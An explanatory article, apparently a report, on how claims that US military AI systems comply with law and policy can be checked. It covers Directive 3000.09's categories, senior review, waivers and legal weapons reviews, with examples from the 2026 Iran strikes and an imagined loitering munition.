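# How claims that military AI complies with the law are verified

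## What it takes to verify a claim of legal compliance

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and strike targets without further human input. Governments that field such systems usually say they do so lawfully. A compliance claim is an official assertion that a named system, or a whole class of systems, meets a legal or policy requirement. Verification is independent when the person checking the claim can see the underlying evidence and does not answer to those who build, buy or use the system. The United States has the fullest public record of such checks. Its Department of Defense (DOD, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) publishes much of its military AI policy, reports to Congress and undergoes outside audits.

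Officials make compliance claims about both autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems, which DOD's rules treat separately. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to decide on, and is not itself a weapon.

In early March 2026, shortly after the US strikes on Iran began, Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command (Centcom), described the command's AI tools as aids for specialists who follow "a rigorous process aligned with US policy, military doctrine and the law". Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that Hawkins declined to name the tools or their suppliers. US forces had by then hit more than 2,000 targets. People familiar with the operation told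 Manson that the tools included Palantir's mission-control platform, the Maven Smart System, which ran Anthropic's language model, Claude. The following week Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised in a video that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not identify any system either, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

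### The five parts of a checkable claim

Nobody outside the military can test Hawkins's statement as it stands. A checker would first have to specify the rule, the system, the software version, the period and the evidence.

Hawkins mentioned policy, doctrine and law but cited no specific provision. Cooper's promise seems more definite, but it does not match the main US rule, Directive 3000.09, which is DOD's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean manual control of the weapon. Cooper's promise could therefore be false without any breach of the directive. The word "appropriate" also makes compliance hard to check, because the US government has called it a flexible term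 whose meaning differs from weapon to weapon. Compliance with a narrower provision, such as a duty to obtain a signature or run a test, is easier to check.

A product's name is often too imprecise to identify the system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The same drone can be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending on how a military operates it. The boundary of a weapon system is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The directive currently excludes systems that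 are not weapons, so the choice of boundary can determine whether it applies.

The software version matters because a test result applies only to the version tested. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the directive, a weapon must be tested again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning. A product can go through dozens of such changes under the same name.

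A claim of compliance also needs dates, because the rules change. DOD issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due in early September, but DOD does not appear to have published it by early December. The meaning of a term can also change. "Responsible AI" is DOD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a January 2026 DOD strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. An official who said in 2024 and again in 2026 that a system followed Responsible AI may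 therefore have made two different claims.

Finally, verifying a claim requires knowing which record would show that it is true, who holds that record and who may read it. The record might be a signed approval, a test report, a lawyer's opinion or a strike log. Hawkins pointed to none of these. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concluded that it was unclear exactly how, and to what extent, US forces were using Maven and other AI tools in Iran. Even the name of the responsible official can be hard to get. Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

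### The example munition

An imagined munition can illustrate the five parts. It searches an area for armoured vehicles, picks one and strikes it without further input. Its maker updates the software every month.

If a spokesperson says only that a munition "complies with DOD policy", nobody can check the claim. To make it checkable, the spokesperson would have to say roughly that the munition, running the May 2026 software and in the mode in which it picks its own target, had passed the senior review under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 by the day it entered service, and that a named office holds the signed approvals and the test report for that software. In the senior review, which the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons, top DOD officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. Once the June update is installed, the claim is still true of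 the May software but no longer covers the weapon that soldiers are carrying.

The maker might reply that the munition needs no such review because it is only semi-autonomous. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the commander did select armoured vehicles in a given area. Just Security doubts that this would be enough. DOD's examples are narrow, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, which suggests that "any armored vehicle" is too broad, although DOD has not stated where the limit lies. Even a narrower order would not settle the matter. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against one formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one. A checker may therefore have to argue about which rule applies before examining any documents.

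### How firmly each kind of rule binds

The law of war consists of treaties and of customs that states accept as law. It binds the United States, and DOD cannot waive it. It requires commanders to keep civilian casualties as low as feasible whatever technology they use, ABC 17 News reported. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but no treaty deals specifically with them. Anyone checking compliance therefore has to apply general duties to software, which takes judgement and seldom gives a clear yes or no.

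A statute binds DOD until Congress changes it, but the three provisions on autonomous weapons that the Congressional Research Service lists only require DOD to inform Congress. They cover changes to Directive 3000.09, the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and waivers, which are decisions to skip the senior review because of urgent military need. The waiver requirement is in U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. None of the three forbids a weapon, and DOD can grant a waiver without breaking these statutes as long as it tells Congress.

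A presidential memorandum binds the executive branch until a president revokes or replaces it. The June 2026 memorandum took one sentence to replace its predecessor. It requires military AI to operate in accordance with applicable laws, policies and guidance, so anyone checking compliance has to consult those other rules. It also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a person harmed by an AI-assisted strike could not sue under it.

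A DOD directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can change it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review required by Directive 3000.09. Breaking a directive is a serious matter inside DOD, but it does not in itself violate the law of war.

Policy memos are the weakest of the five. In a 2021 memo, the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets of Responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, told NPR for *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are "a memo" and "not a department instruction", though DOD has signalled that its staff should implement them. Ignoring the tenets may be unwise but is not necessarily unlawful, and following them does not show that a programme meets any legal duty.

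Principles set out in a memo can become binding, however, if a stronger rule requires compliance with them. DOD adopted its AI Ethical Principles in a 2020 memo, and Directive 3000.09 now requires AI in the weapons it covers, including the example munition, to be consistent with those principles. The directive does not extend this requirement to decision-support systems.

### Three questions that official statements merge

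When DOD revised the directive in January 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks declared, in a Department of Defense release, that DOD was committed to developing and employing all its weapon systems "in a responsible and lawful manner". That sentence runs together three questions, each with its own evidence:

1. Is the weapon lawful in itself? The evidence is the legal review, a government lawyer's written opinion on whether the weapon is lawful in itself and in its intended use.
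2. Did DOD follow the required procedure? The evidence is a set of approvals, test reports and notices to Congress.
3. Was a particular use lawful? The evidence is what the commander knew at the time, what the system displayed and what happened on the ground.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The example munition could pass its legal review and its senior review, and a commander could still use it unlawfully by sending it over a road where it is most likely to hit tractors and refugees' trucks. Or DOD could breach the directive by fielding it with neither a senior review nor a waiver, but every strike might be lawful if soldiers fired it only at tanks in empty desert. The third question also arises again with each strike, and US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran by the time of Cooper's video.

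With decision-support systems, the third question often matters most. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men inside died. The survivor, Barakat, who lost his right arm, said that they were farm labourers on their way home. Maven did not fire anything, so a legal review of the weapon or a senior review under Directive 3000.09 would reveal little about what went wrong, if anything did. The relevant facts are what the commander took the vehicle to be and on what grounds. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, then later opened a second review and never released the results.

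### A scale of evidence

Claims also differ in how much stands behind them. The table sets out six grades, applied to the example munition.

| Grade | Evidence | What it would be for the example munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bare statement | A spokesperson declares that the munition is lawful |
| 2 | Internal sign-off | DOD officials or lawyers sign an approval |
| 3 | Internal but separate testing | A DOD test office outside the programme tries the munition under realistic conditions |
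| 4 | Confidential report to legislators | DOD informs the defence committees, in secret, that it approved the munition |
| 5 | Outside audit | Auditors who work for Congress read the approvals and test reports |
| 6 | Evidence open to the public | Anyone can read those records, perhaps with some passages blacked out |

Hawkins and Cooper both offered grade 1 evidence. The grades rank evidence by how far it has passed beyond the people who want the weapon, which is only a rough guide to its quality. DOD writes the reports that legislators receive, so a careful test at grade 3 may reveal more about the munition than a two-page letter at grade 4. Audits also vary in quality. GAO's October 2026 audit relied partly on a survey of officials who were building the systems. Grade 6 requires the underlying records to be public, so a press release alone does not qualify.

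Fully independent verification begins at grade 5. Testers at grade 3 are independent of the weapon programme but answer to the Secretary of Defense, whose department buys and uses the weapon. Legislators, at grade 4, are independent of DOD but can verify a claim only if they see the records behind the report.

### The bodies that produce and check the evidence

Six bodies matter most in the United States:

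- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with the office of the same name (CDAO for both), leads AI policy in DOD and promotes the use of AI.
- The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges, independently of the weapon programmes, whether a weapon works under realistic conditions.
- The general counsel is DOD's chief lawyer.
- The inspector general audits and investigates DOD from within, and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary.
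- GAO audits federal agencies for Congress.
- The armed services committees of the House and the Senate draft the yearly defence act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and receive DOD's reports.

On 13 November 2026 DOD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A September executive order had required all federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent notes that the new wording does not change existing AI regulations. The directive and GAO's audit use the older name.

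The office has two jobs that can conflict. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Leadership* page, from before the renaming, described its head as leading "the acceleration" of AI adoption, while GAO lists oversight of Responsible AI among the same officer's duties. In August 2025 DOD moved the office down a level, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The CDAO, the general counsel and DOT&E all have representatives in the working group that advises on those approvals. A favourable assessment from the CDAO is therefore an internal sign-off, grade 2 on the scale, even when another part of DOD built the system.

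The committees can prompt an outside check, but it takes time. GAO did its audit because of a provision in a 2024 Senate report and published the result in October 2026. In that time, the example munition would have received at least twenty software updates.

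## Finding out whether a weapon needed senior approval and got it

Senior review under Directive 3000.09 covers only some autonomous weapons. Other weapons, and nearly all other military AI, go through ordinary procedures, so anyone checking a claim of compliance with the directive has to classify the system before looking for signatures. The text to use is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January that year and includes a one-page flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the senior review.

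### Systems outside the directive

The directive applies to armed platforms, with or without people on board, and to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines or unexploded ordnance. It also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had similar exclusions, except for that last one.

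The rules in Directive 3000.09 on approval, testing and training do not apply to decision-support systems, such as software that ranks buildings for a commander to strike, because these systems do not release munitions. This is true however heavily the commander relies on the ranking. An official who says that such software complies with the directive therefore tells us very little.

CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system might change less than it seems. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already includes systems that cue potential targets to an operator or rank selected targets. Software that leaves the choice of target to a person would probably fall into that category, so it would have to meet the directive's rules on testing and legal review but would still not need senior approval. Only software that selects targets without a person, which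 CSIS also means to include, would need that approval.

### Classifying the weapon

The directive sorts weapons mainly by what the operator decides and much less by how sophisticated the software is. The Congressional Research Service matches the categories to the phrases officials and journalists tend to use.

| Category | What the operator does | Common phrase | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
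| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets | Human in the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon and can stop it | Human on the loop | Yes, apart from some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Human out of the loop | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A supervised weapon is still autonomous, because it fires if its operator does nothing. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode also counts as autonomous for the review, even if soldiers expect to use the semi-autonomous mode nearly all the time.

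The glossary defines "specific target group" more clearly than Just Security's doubts would suggest. A general class or type of target does not qualify, and the Department of Defense gives "a particular model of tank" as an example of what is too broad. So the maker of the example munition cannot call it semi-autonomous.

Homing missiles are harder to classify. A "fire and forget" missile finds its target after launch without further help from the crew. It counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only targets an operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A missile fired at a lone ship in open water easily meets that test, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait may not. In such a case, a checker needs the written tactics as well as the design documents to classify the missile.

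### The exemptions

Besides semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon from the senior review. The first is a supervised weapon that defends a base, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in numbers too large for people to handle one at a time. An example is a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The second is a supervised weapon that protects deployed drones or uncrewed vessels. The third is a weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

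In all three cases the target must be materiel, which means military equipment. The 2012 version had roughly the same effect, because it barred supervised defensive weapons from selecting humans as targets. It had no exemption for protecting uncrewed craft. The 2023 revision added one, which widened the class of weapons that can skip the review just as armed forces were buying many more drones.

An exempt weapon must still meet the directive's rules on testing, human judgment and legal review. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, must ensure that DOD's guidance requires staff to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. If an official says that a weapon did not need senior review, the checker should ask for those two documents.

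The armed service that wants a weapon is the first to judge whether it needs senior review, since the service has to submit it for approval. The service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group but does not have to. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the directive should be clearer about who makes this decision. The criticism is fair, because the directive gives no office the specific job of catching a weapon that a service has put in the wrong category.

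### The two approvals

A weapon that needs the senior review must pass it twice, and all three officials have to approve each time. If any of them refuses, the instruction in the flow chart is "Do not develop or field the system." The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews, but the third official is different in each.

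| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated that they can |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate finding |
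| Risk to anything that is not a target | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate finding |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises both the chance and the consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in use or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
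| Operators | No separate finding | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist for consistency with them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The three officials must "verify" each point, but the directive sets no thresholds, such as how often a weapon may mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the officials judge what is acceptable.

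The dates for approval depend on how "formal development" and "fielding" are defined. Formal development begins at Milestone B, a standard decision point in DOD purchasing, for major acquisition programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Fielding means making a weapon, even a prototype, available for operational use, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A unit could therefore try an unapproved weapon on a training range, but could not avoid the approval requirement by calling wartime use an experiment.

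The Working Group supports the approving officials in both rounds and helps a service identify problems in advance, but it cannot grant approval itself. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair, and every member must be a federal employee or an active-duty member of the armed forces. Its advice therefore counts as internal sign-off, grade 2 on the scale of evidence, even if it is very good.

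The full procedure for a weapon produces a request to the Under Secretary for Policy, two sets of approvals by three officials, preliminary and final legal reviews, and test records. The directive does not require DOD to publish any of these.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, exempt or not, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines "operator" but not this phrase. The Congressional Research Service explains it as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper, according to which the appropriate level can differ even between functions of a single weapon. Two reviewers could therefore both read the rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same munition.

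Some of the directive's other requirements are easier to test, and a checker can use them as partial substitutes. A tester can measure whether a munition stops searching when its time limit expires, whether it stays inside its set area and whether a trained soldier can switch it off. An inspector can check whether the operators have completed their training. These checks don't establish whether the time and area limits were appropriate. For example, a munition may pass by reliably shutting down after six hours, even if that is far too long for a commander to predict which vehicles will come down the road.

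The 2023 revision also slightly loosened the standard of proof. In the 2012 text, testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while in the current text they "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do so. The new wording is more realistic about what testing can achieve, but it gives officials another term to interpret.

Allied rules are no firmer, because they also rely on the word "appropriate". The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the American phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

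Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without an operator in the loop. This is one of the few official claims about military AI that a member of the public can check in an afternoon.

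### Skipping the review

The Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries who take part in the approvals may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The directive does not define the "urgent military need" that justifies a waiver, and it does not limit how long a waiver lasts.

It is not obvious whether a waiver removes the legal review as well as the senior review. Under the 2012 version the legal review plainly stayed in place, because the waiver paragraph made an exception for "the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 paragraph has no such exception and allows a waiver of everything in the section on senior review, including the officials' duty to verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Read alone, it seems to let the Deputy Secretary field a weapon that no lawyer has examined.

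However, the waiver does not cover a separate section of the Department of Defense's directive, which requires the armed services to ensure that lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. The service still needs a legal review, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that it exists. The directive's testing rules are also in a separate section and still apply. A checker who learns of a waiver should therefore still ask for the legal review and the test report.

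### The example munition

The example munition is armed and selects its own targets, so the directive applies and the munition is autonomous. It attacks instead of defending and uses lethal force, so no exemption fits and it needs both approvals.

Suppose the Army is buying the munition and the purchase is too small to count as a major acquisition programme. The Army must then get the first approval before it decides to enter formal development, which starts after the preliminary design review. It might show that the munition searches only inside an area set by the commander, for at most twenty minutes, and then disarms itself. It would also have to explain how the design and the planned use account for tractors and refugees' trucks that may be in the area. By the second approval, the Army needs test results, trained operators and a finished legal review, not just plans.

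The monthly software updates complicate this. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. Adding supply trucks to the target list would probably require a new review, while fixing a navigation fault probably would not. A retrained recognition model that looks for the same vehicles but makes different mistakes might or might not require one. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", so a checker would want the Army's reasoning for each update it kept under the old approval. The approval may well cover the June software even though the test report covers only the May software.

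The munition would be semi-autonomous if it still found armoured vehicles itself but sent a picture of each one to a soldier, who had to choose a vehicle before it attacked. It would then no longer need review and approval by senior DOD officials, even if the airframe, warhead and recognition software stayed the same. The Army should record why the weapon is exempt, and it must still test the weapon and get a legal review.

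The change may matter a great deal in practice, or hardly at all. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time for the soldier's choice, so a soldier who accepts forty pictures in ten minutes counts as having selected forty targets, the same as one who studies each picture for an hour.

The old autonomous mode may also still be in the code. The exemption covers weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so the Army could argue that a locked mode does not count. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. Checking that they have obeyed this rule would require finding out who can unlock the mode and whether the munition keeps a record of the unlocking.

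### What DOD has disclosed about its reviews

DOD has disclosed almost nothing about how it applies this procedure to real weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review. The directive was then seven years old. Asked at a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023 whether that had changed, a DOD official declined to comment on individual weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or had already developed them.

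The 2019 finding has at least three possible explanations. Every weapon up to then may have been semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt. DOD may have reviewed some weapons in secret. Or it may have fielded a weapon without the required review. The first seems the most likely for the early years because the definition of "semi-autonomous" covers so many guided weapons, but the public evidence does not rule out the other two.

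Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic jointly reviewed the 2023 directive and found it flawed. They noted that it closely follows the 2012 version and binds only the Department of Defense. An intelligence agency outside the department could therefore use an autonomous weapon without violating it. Human Rights Watch also argued that without more transparency, outsiders cannot monitor whether the department follows its own policy.

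DOD says Directive 3000.09 adds a safeguard to those that already exist. According to the department's 2023 announcement, which Army Recognition reprinted, all weapons go through extensive testing and review, and the directive "requires something more" for autonomous weapons that are not exempt. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. But outside experts told Breaking Defense (2023) in February that the revision's flow chart and Working Group had turned a vague process into one that officials could carry out.

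DOD is right that the review is in addition to other checks, and a weapon that passes both rounds has faced more scrutiny than most. This still does not answer the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders can learn from a clear procedure which documents should exist but cannot find out whether any of them do.

### The update ordered in June 2026

Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the first major revision came more than ten years later. President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days for the next one. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the memorandum came a few months after DOD's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

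The memorandum does not specify which paragraphs of the directive should change. According to the White House text, the update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. DOD could cite the language on barriers to shorten the senior review, or the language on reliability, control and testing to extend it.

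Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that speed would win. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke such incidents to cost the United States its bases abroad. The letter put six numbered questions, with answers due by 26 June:

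1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from targets recommended by decision-support systems?
2. Has DOD assessed whether adversaries want to exploit incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory?
3. How is DOD balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries manipulate the weapons?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
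5. Has DOD briefed allies about autonomous weapons that it fields in their territory or moves through it?
6. Which staff work on preventing and responding to civilian harm from these systems?

An answer to the fifth question could show whether DOD has fielded any autonomous weapons. But Gallego did not ask how many weapons had passed the senior review, how many had failed or how many had received a waiver. Those numbers would have given Congress better evidence of whether DOD follows the directive. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week.

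Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried about the update and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first. But he saw a chance for Congress to write the role of human judgment into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said that any policy in this field could be outdated six months later, which is an argument for the yearly reviews that the memorandum also ordered.

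The definitions are also in dispute. Just Security argued in July that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms. It asked DOD to tighten the existing definitions rather than replace them. Tighter definitions would help a checker more in the short run than the broader one CSIS proposes, because they would settle cases such as the scattered tank formation.

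There is no sign of a published update, so the 2023 text is still the one to check claims against. DOD could have revised the directive without publishing the new version, but it would have had to inform the defence committees within 30 days, so their staff would be the people to ask.

Meanwhile, the department is reorganising around the weapons that the directive governs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. The milestones Vincent lists include talks with Congress about giving the command its own purchasing powers, but they do not include a date for the overdue directive. The 2023 text names the bodies that must submit weapons for senior review: the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence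 agencies and field activities. A new command that bought its own weapons would not be on that list, although the general requirement for approval would still apply to those weapons.

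## Checking the legal review of a weapon

Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that DOD buys needs a legal review, even if it has an exemption or a waiver, so a checker can expect to find a lawyer's opinion on it. But the opinion covers a narrower question than most people mean when they ask whether a weapon is lawful, and the lawyer works mainly from facts that other people supply.

### What the lawyer decides

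In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent the US government a questionnaire about its legal reviews. The reply from the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) runs to about forty pages and cites the rules of that time, some of which DOD has since replaced. It gives three questions for the lawyer to consider:

1. Does a treaty or customary law ban this class of weapon? A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, however soldiers use them.
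2. Is the intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning more suffering than military necessity justifies?
3. Is the weapon indiscriminate by nature? This covers weapons designed for attacking civilians, such as the bombs that Japan sent up on free-floating balloons in the Second World War. It also covers "blind" weapons that nobody can direct at a military target with any degree of certainty.

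Most weapons pass. The lawyer then looks for legal restrictions specific to that type of weapon, such as the special rules on mines.

For the example munition, the first two questions are easy. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, and an ordinary anti-tank warhead causes no forbidden kind of injury. The third is harder. Suppose the munition mistakes one tractor in twenty for an armoured vehicle. DOD's standard sets no acceptable error rate. It treats a weapon as indiscriminate by nature only if using it would "necessarily" violate the rules on attacks, and using this munition against tanks in empty desert would not. DOD also told SIPRI that poor technical performance does not generally make a weapon illegal, and that forces would be more likely to stop using a bad weapon for practical reasons. A munition could therefore receive a favourable legal opinion and still make mistakes quite often.

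The rules on attacks require commanders to attack only military targets (distinction), not to attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm (precautions). Whether an attack complies depends on the situation, so commanders usually make that judgement. A lawyer reviewing a weapon years earlier can assess only whether the weapon would let commanders comply.

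There is no settled rule on how closely the lawyer must examine the way a weapon will be used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, targeting issues generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, although the lawyer should consider them if there is a specific plan for using it. The Air Force's 2011 instruction excluded legal issues of use from the review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviewers should examine whether a weapon makes the rules on attacks harder to obey and, if it does, attach conditions to their approval. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist.

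### Where the duty comes from

For most states, the duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", as quoted by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The words "in some" matter a good deal for AI, because a reviewer who finds that a weapon would be lawful in the desert but unlawful in a town has to say so.

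The United States is not a party. Its duty to review weapons comes from DOD policy, mainly one paragraph of Directive 5000.01, the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020). That paragraph requires weapons to comply with the law of war and an authorised DOD attorney to review the intended purchase. Directive 2311.01 sets up the department's wider law of war programme. The edition in force in 2017 referred readers to Directive 5000.01 for weapons reviews and required commanders to have legal advisers available during operations. DOD replaced that edition in July 2020, according to the department's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*.

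If the Army fielded the example munition with no legal review, it would violate DOD policy but, in the US government's view, no international rule. The United States has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. But the ICRC argues that a duty to review weapons also follows from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties promise to "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan accepts this argument for reviews just before fielding, but not for the earlier reviews that Article 36 demands. The dispute would matter if DOD dropped its formal reviews, but it has had little practical effect so far because DOD set them up in 1974, before the Protocol existed.

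DOD's purchasing rules are also changing. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes an overhaul that puts more emphasis on speed. Before relying on the paragraph on legal review, a checker should confirm that it is still in the current rules.

### A review from request to opinion

DOD has no single review procedure. Its general policy does not say who must request a review or at what stage, so each service has its own rules. Directive 3000.09 sets the timing only for weapons that need the senior review. DOD can shorten the buying process when troops need a weapon quickly, but the weapon must still be reviewed.

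If the Army is buying the example munition, the weapon goes for review to the National Security Law Division in the office of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior military lawyer. This procedure is in a September 2019 edition of the Army's regulation, listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. The older regulation that DOD described to SIPRI required the "materiel developer", the office responsible for acquiring the weapon, to send a general description of it, including its mission and its intended effect on the target. Test results were acceptable as evidence. The Judge Advocate General could request more information from the developer, the Surgeon General or any other part of DOD.

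The Navy's 2011 rules required much more. The command requesting a review had to list all the weapon's parts and explain in plain language how it worked, how many people it took to operate and exactly how the Navy planned to use it. The command also had to describe the weapon's effects on bodies and objects, supply any test data and compare its accuracy with that of similar weapons that lawyers had already reviewed.

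That comparison works better for shells than for recognition software. Two munitions may both hit the wrong vehicle 5% of the time, but one may make its mistakes at random and the other nearly always on farm machinery. The second would be especially dangerous in farming country, despite the identical error rates.

Once the lawyer has the facts, they give an opinion on whether buying the weapon is consistent with the law. The lawyer may recommend training, doctrine or rules of engagement, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) cannot impose any of them alone. When SIPRI asked whether the opinion is binding and whether anyone can appeal against it, DOD answered both questions by saying that its policy is to comply with international law, so an unlawful purchase would be inconsistent with that policy. This leaves open what happens when a programme office disagrees with the lawyer.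 DOD's General Counsel would most likely settle such a dispute, since a charter (U.S. Department of Defense, 2013) gives that office the job of guiding and coordinating significant legal issues in weapons reviews.

A checker who does obtain a favourable opinion should therefore look for evidence that its recommendations were carried out, since advice that nobody follows protects nobody. If the lawyer advised keeping the example munition away from roads that civilians use, that advice should appear in the training course or the rules of engagement.

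### Who may read the opinion

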